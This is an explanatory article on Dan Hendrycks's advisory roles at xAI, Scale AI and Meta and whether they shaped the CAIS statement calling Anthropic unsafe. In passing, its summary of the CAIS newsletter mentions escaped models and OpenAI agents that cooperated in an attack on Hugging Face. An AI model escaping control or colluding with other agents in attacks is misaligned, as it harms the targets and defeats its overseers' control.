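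*Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper Hendrycks wrote with Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, raises a different problem because it recommends government policy. It argues that countries should deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. If one country tried to build it, rivals could sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centers. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and strengthening America's chip industry and its military use of AI.

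The last recommendation suited Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon. The rest of the paper is less convenient for an AI supplier, because it opposes a government crash program to build superintelligence that would have needed an enormous amount of data. Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the AI war, so he may have moved further toward Hendrycks's position than the other way around.

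Schmidt's money matters more than that of his coauthor Wang. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, has paid for CAIS projects, while Scale paid Hendrycks $12 a year. Still, no named critic seems to have called the exam or the paper a conflict of interest. The paper listed Wang's job, so readers could at least see which company he ran.

### Leaving the companies

Hendrycks gave up his company posts in November 2026. On November 18 he spoke at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had stopped advising several AI companies on safety only hours before (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). CAIS released the MisAnthropic Statement the same day. Barbaro's remark is the best available evidence for the date, but some of the posts may have ended earlier.

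Hendrycks's profile that month listed xAI, Scale AI and Meta AI as former roles. Wang left Scale in June 2025 to become Meta's chief AI officer, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, but there is no evidence that he brought Hendrycks with him. Meta also bought 49% of Scale that June. From at least then, Hendrycks was advising a company partly owned by a developer that had opposed SB 1047. Since he was so open about his terms at xAI and Scale, he should also publish the dates, duties and pay of the Meta post.

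He reportedly explained that AI companies are too constrained for advising to improve matters much, which is easy to believe given xAI's record. His explanation also largely supports the critic who doubted in 2023 that an adviser would change a company's direction. The advisory roles may still have been worth trying, since Hendrycks couldn't have known in advance how little influence he would have. But if advising achieved little, xAI benefited from his reputation for three years and gave up little in return.

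His policy views had hardened by the time he left. In an earlier interview, Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he had suggested requiring AI companies to keep their voluntary commitments. At the summit he said he used to favor narrow technical rules like these, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." He called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for specialized systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

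A pause like that would stop xAI and Meta as well as Anthropic. It is hard to imagine an adviser to xAI demanding one, though Hendrycks backed SB 1047 while he was advising xAI. Perhaps his posts had kept him from calling for a pause sooner. Or he may have lost faith in the companies first and then resigned, which fits his own explanation better.

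## Do his company ties bear on the 2026 statement against Anthropic?

Hendrycks advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for about three years, and then led a public campaign that called Anthropic unsafe. That history is a good reason to check his claims, but anyone can check the main facts behind the campaign without trusting him. His ties therefore matter more to the question of why CAIS targeted Anthropic and not xAI.

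### What the signatories said

CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

In the three-sentence statement, the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also say it uses its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public despite weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people should reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

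About 430 people had signed by Thursday evening, as Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported, and more than 1,000 by November 24.

CAIS said in its press release for the launch, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a coalition. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the statement. "Led" is more accurate, since the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS.

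### The evidence, and Anthropic's answers

CAIS backed the statement with three charges, summarized in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but pitches it to investors as a core advantage. On June 4, 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report saying that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years, and called on the major labs to slow down or pause. Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale days earlier (Fudan University, 2026), and some observers linked the filing to the report. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

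Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to the statement directly. Ten days after the launch, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who said the company wanted "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that another spokesperson had said in September that the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful, verifiable way to pace its releases together. So Anthropic's position is that everyone should slow down together, and that a careful company should stay near the front until they do.

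That position is at least consistent. Whether it is right depends on whether a careful competitor makes the race safer or just faster, and nobody has shown which. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the signatories, does not rule it out. Posting as So8res (2026), he wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he had no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you can do it more safely than others. He argues that a company that does this must also do everything it can to end the race, and that Anthropic doesn't.

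The second charge concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. CAIS says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. According to CAIS's March summary in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, Anthropic argued that other companies would not stop, so if it alone kept stricter rules, it would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk.

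The last charge is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The best-known example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to some congressional offices and that Politico published on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already in Congress, and thought it might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now.

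Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language at policymakers' request and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it will settle for. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft.

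Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller defense in December, after Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote that people should now judge the company by its actions. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Amodei admitted that the draft had gone too far in overriding state laws and that he had never read it. But he also said that Anthropic had pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in five states and helped Illinois pass the country's strongest AI law.

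If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic has lobbied in both directions, and only some of its lobbying was "self-serving." He also says in his post that he personally drafted several alternative designs for SB 1047 and wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, because he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one large company stayed neutral. The CAIS Action Fund was co-sponsoring the bill, so Hendrycks has a history with Anthropic's lobbying that is unrelated to xAI.

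### The case for a conflict of interest

No named person seems to have argued in public that Hendrycks's company ties lie behind the statement. The facts that such an argument could use are these:

- Hendrycks had been xAI's safety adviser since 2023.
- Devin Kim, the president of CAIS, came from xAI.
- Igor Babuschkin, who cofounded xAI and whom Hendrycks emailed before joining it, signed the statement.

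The timing makes the first of these more awkward. The moderator at the DealBook Summit said Hendrycks gave up his company posts only hours before the launch. If so, he was probably still advising one or more AI companies while CAIS was collecting signatures, since Nobel laureates and Harvard law professors don't usually sign statements at a few hours' notice. He could settle this by saying when each post ended.

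The website lists Babuschkin as a cofounder of xAI and gives the former jobs of several other signatories, including former OpenAI and Google employees. Hendrycks appears at the bottom of the list only as executive director of CAIS. An investor who read the page would have learned about Babuschkin's tie to a competitor but not about Hendrycks's. Disclosure mattered most on this page, though Hendrycks was hardly hiding his xAI role, which he had disclosed many times elsewhere.

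However, Hendrycks had no xAI shares and took a salary of a dollar a year, so he wouldn't gain financially if investors turned away from Anthropic. He says he no longer advises AI companies. On the day of the launch, he also called for a pause on large training runs that would stop xAI too, which suggests he wasn't trying to help it.

The list of signatories also makes it hard to see the statement as a favor to xAI. Holly Elmore and Joep Meindertsma, who lead or founded groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, signed it. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who attacks the ideas behind both camps. None of the roughly 90 people shown on the site lists a current job at xAI, OpenAI, Google or Meta.

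However, people with different interests can still have the same opponent. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that refused to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thomas Wolf, who signed the statement against Anthropic, cofounded Hugging Face, a company built around sharing such models. He and other open-source signatories have a business reason to want Anthropic to have less influence in Washington. So although the mix of signatories is good evidence that xAI's interests didn't produce the statement, it doesn't show that the signatories were disinterested.

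### Checking a charge without trusting Hendrycks

A conflict of interest makes a person's word weaker evidence, but it doesn't change facts that other people can look up. For example, a reader who distrusts Hendrycks completely can still check the charge about the Responsible Scaling Policy by finding out whether Anthropic changed the policy.

Anthropic did make the change, and it defended the decision, so CAIS didn't invent it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who is far from an ally of CAIS, also criticized the change. She thinks Anthropic's safety policy always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm that chatbots do now. She still concluded that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" because it no longer helped the business.

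The signatories also say Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges. That word may fit some earlier change, but it doesn't fit the February one CAIS relies on, which Khlaaf called "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". This is the sort of exaggeration a reader should look for when the writer may have a motive, although campaigners with no conflict of interest exaggerate too.

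### Why Anthropic and not xAI?

A conflict of interest could more easily have affected CAIS's choice of which company to criticize. Even if every charge is true, CAIS could be criticizing Anthropic for things it doesn't criticize at other companies.

The signatories say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as the safety company. Elmore, who has no known tie to xAI, made the same argument at more length in *Anthropic delenda est*. She called Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company" because it does the same harm as the others and also persuades people that superintelligence can be safe in the right hands. This is a coherent reason to start with Anthropic, but it is an accusation of hypocrisy, and a less hypocritical company can be more dangerous.

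The CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks helps write, gives a rough idea of how the center treats different companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* put out 12 issues from mid-June to late November 2026. These are the companies in the main headlines, counting one that names Anthropic's model Fable 5 and not the company:

| Company | Headlines | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Fable 5 and the government's limits on it, escaped models, a resignation, the statement |
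| OpenAI | 4 | Model releases, escaped models, agents that cooperated before a cyberattack |
| xAI (as SpaceXAI) | 1 | A model release |
| Meta | 1 | A model release |
| Google | 0 | None |

CAIS did not criticize only Anthropic. OpenAI got almost as many headlines and some of the worst news, including two issues in a row on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Few headlines criticized xAI, but few criticized Google either, and Hendrycks is not known to have advised Google. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI made more news. Headlines are also a crude measure, because an issue can criticize a company that its headline doesn't mention.

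The March issue is more revealing. It complained that "None of Anthropic, OpenAI, or DeepMind" had robust commitments against releasing models they judged highly dangerous. It left out xAI, which Hendrycks was advising, though the company's poor safety record meant it belonged there. xAI appeared only in the list of business news, as an acquisition by SpaceX. The issue was not hostile to Anthropic, and it fairly covered the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled Anthropic a security risk after it refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. CAIS reported a legal analysis that found the label questionable.

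The closest comparison is with SpaceX's share sale. CAIS apparently didn't join the safety groups that warned SpaceX's investors about xAI, but it organized the protest itself before Anthropic went public. Hendrycks may have had other reasons for the difference, such as having given up on advising companies by November. Still, of everything on the public record, this difference best fits the argument that he had a conflict of interest.

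### His own reasons

Hendrycks had explained some of his hostility to Anthropic ten weeks earlier in *Suicidal Compassion*, his September 9 essay attacking utilitarianism at AI companies. Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces. If AIs can be happy and could one day vastly outnumber people, a strict utilitarian might accept a serious risk of human extinction to create them.

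The essay is tagged Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but not xAI. Hendrycks returned to its theme in November, when, as Constantin reported, he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". On this view, Anthropic's sincerity makes things worse, because people who believe they are saving the world will excuse a lot of their own conduct.

This is decent evidence that he opposes Anthropic for reasons of his own, but it is less clear that those reasons are fair. Anthropic's leaders say they want to protect humanity, and a company can race ahead for money or out of fear of its rivals even if no one there wants to replace people with blissful machines. The essay's tags also include accelerationism, the philosophy of Verdon, whose signature Hendrycks accepted two months later.

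### Has Anthropic captured the safety groups?

Hendrycks has also questioned the independence of others. He says that people at AI safety groups agreed with the statement in private but feared for their relationships or funding, and that Anthropic has nearly captured those who are supposed to hold it to account.

He named no group, so nobody can check the claim, and no group seems to have answered it. The claim is plausible. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported, and for most of its history the company counted that community among its closest allies. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the field's largest donors, was an early investor. A small nonprofit could easily decide that signing wasn't worth the trouble. It could also have declined because it thought the statement was wrong or too personal, but Hendrycks's account gives little weight to those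 reasons.

"Nearly captured" is too strong, because leaders of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and several other safety groups signed the statement. A month earlier, safety advocates had attacked Anthropic's draft bill so fiercely that the company promised changes. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a description of their mood as "viscerally angry". Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He has also publicly criticized xAI, as one of the former OpenAI employees who wrote to SpaceX's investors about it.

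Hendrycks's own company roles only partly meet the standard he applies to these groups. xAI and Scale AI paid him almost nothing, so he had little reason to fear for his funding. But he did have relationships to protect, and in July 2025 he publicly defended xAI's unpublished safety tests. If a group is captured when it keeps quiet about Anthropic to stay on good terms with the company, then CAIS should explain why it didn't sign the letter about xAI.
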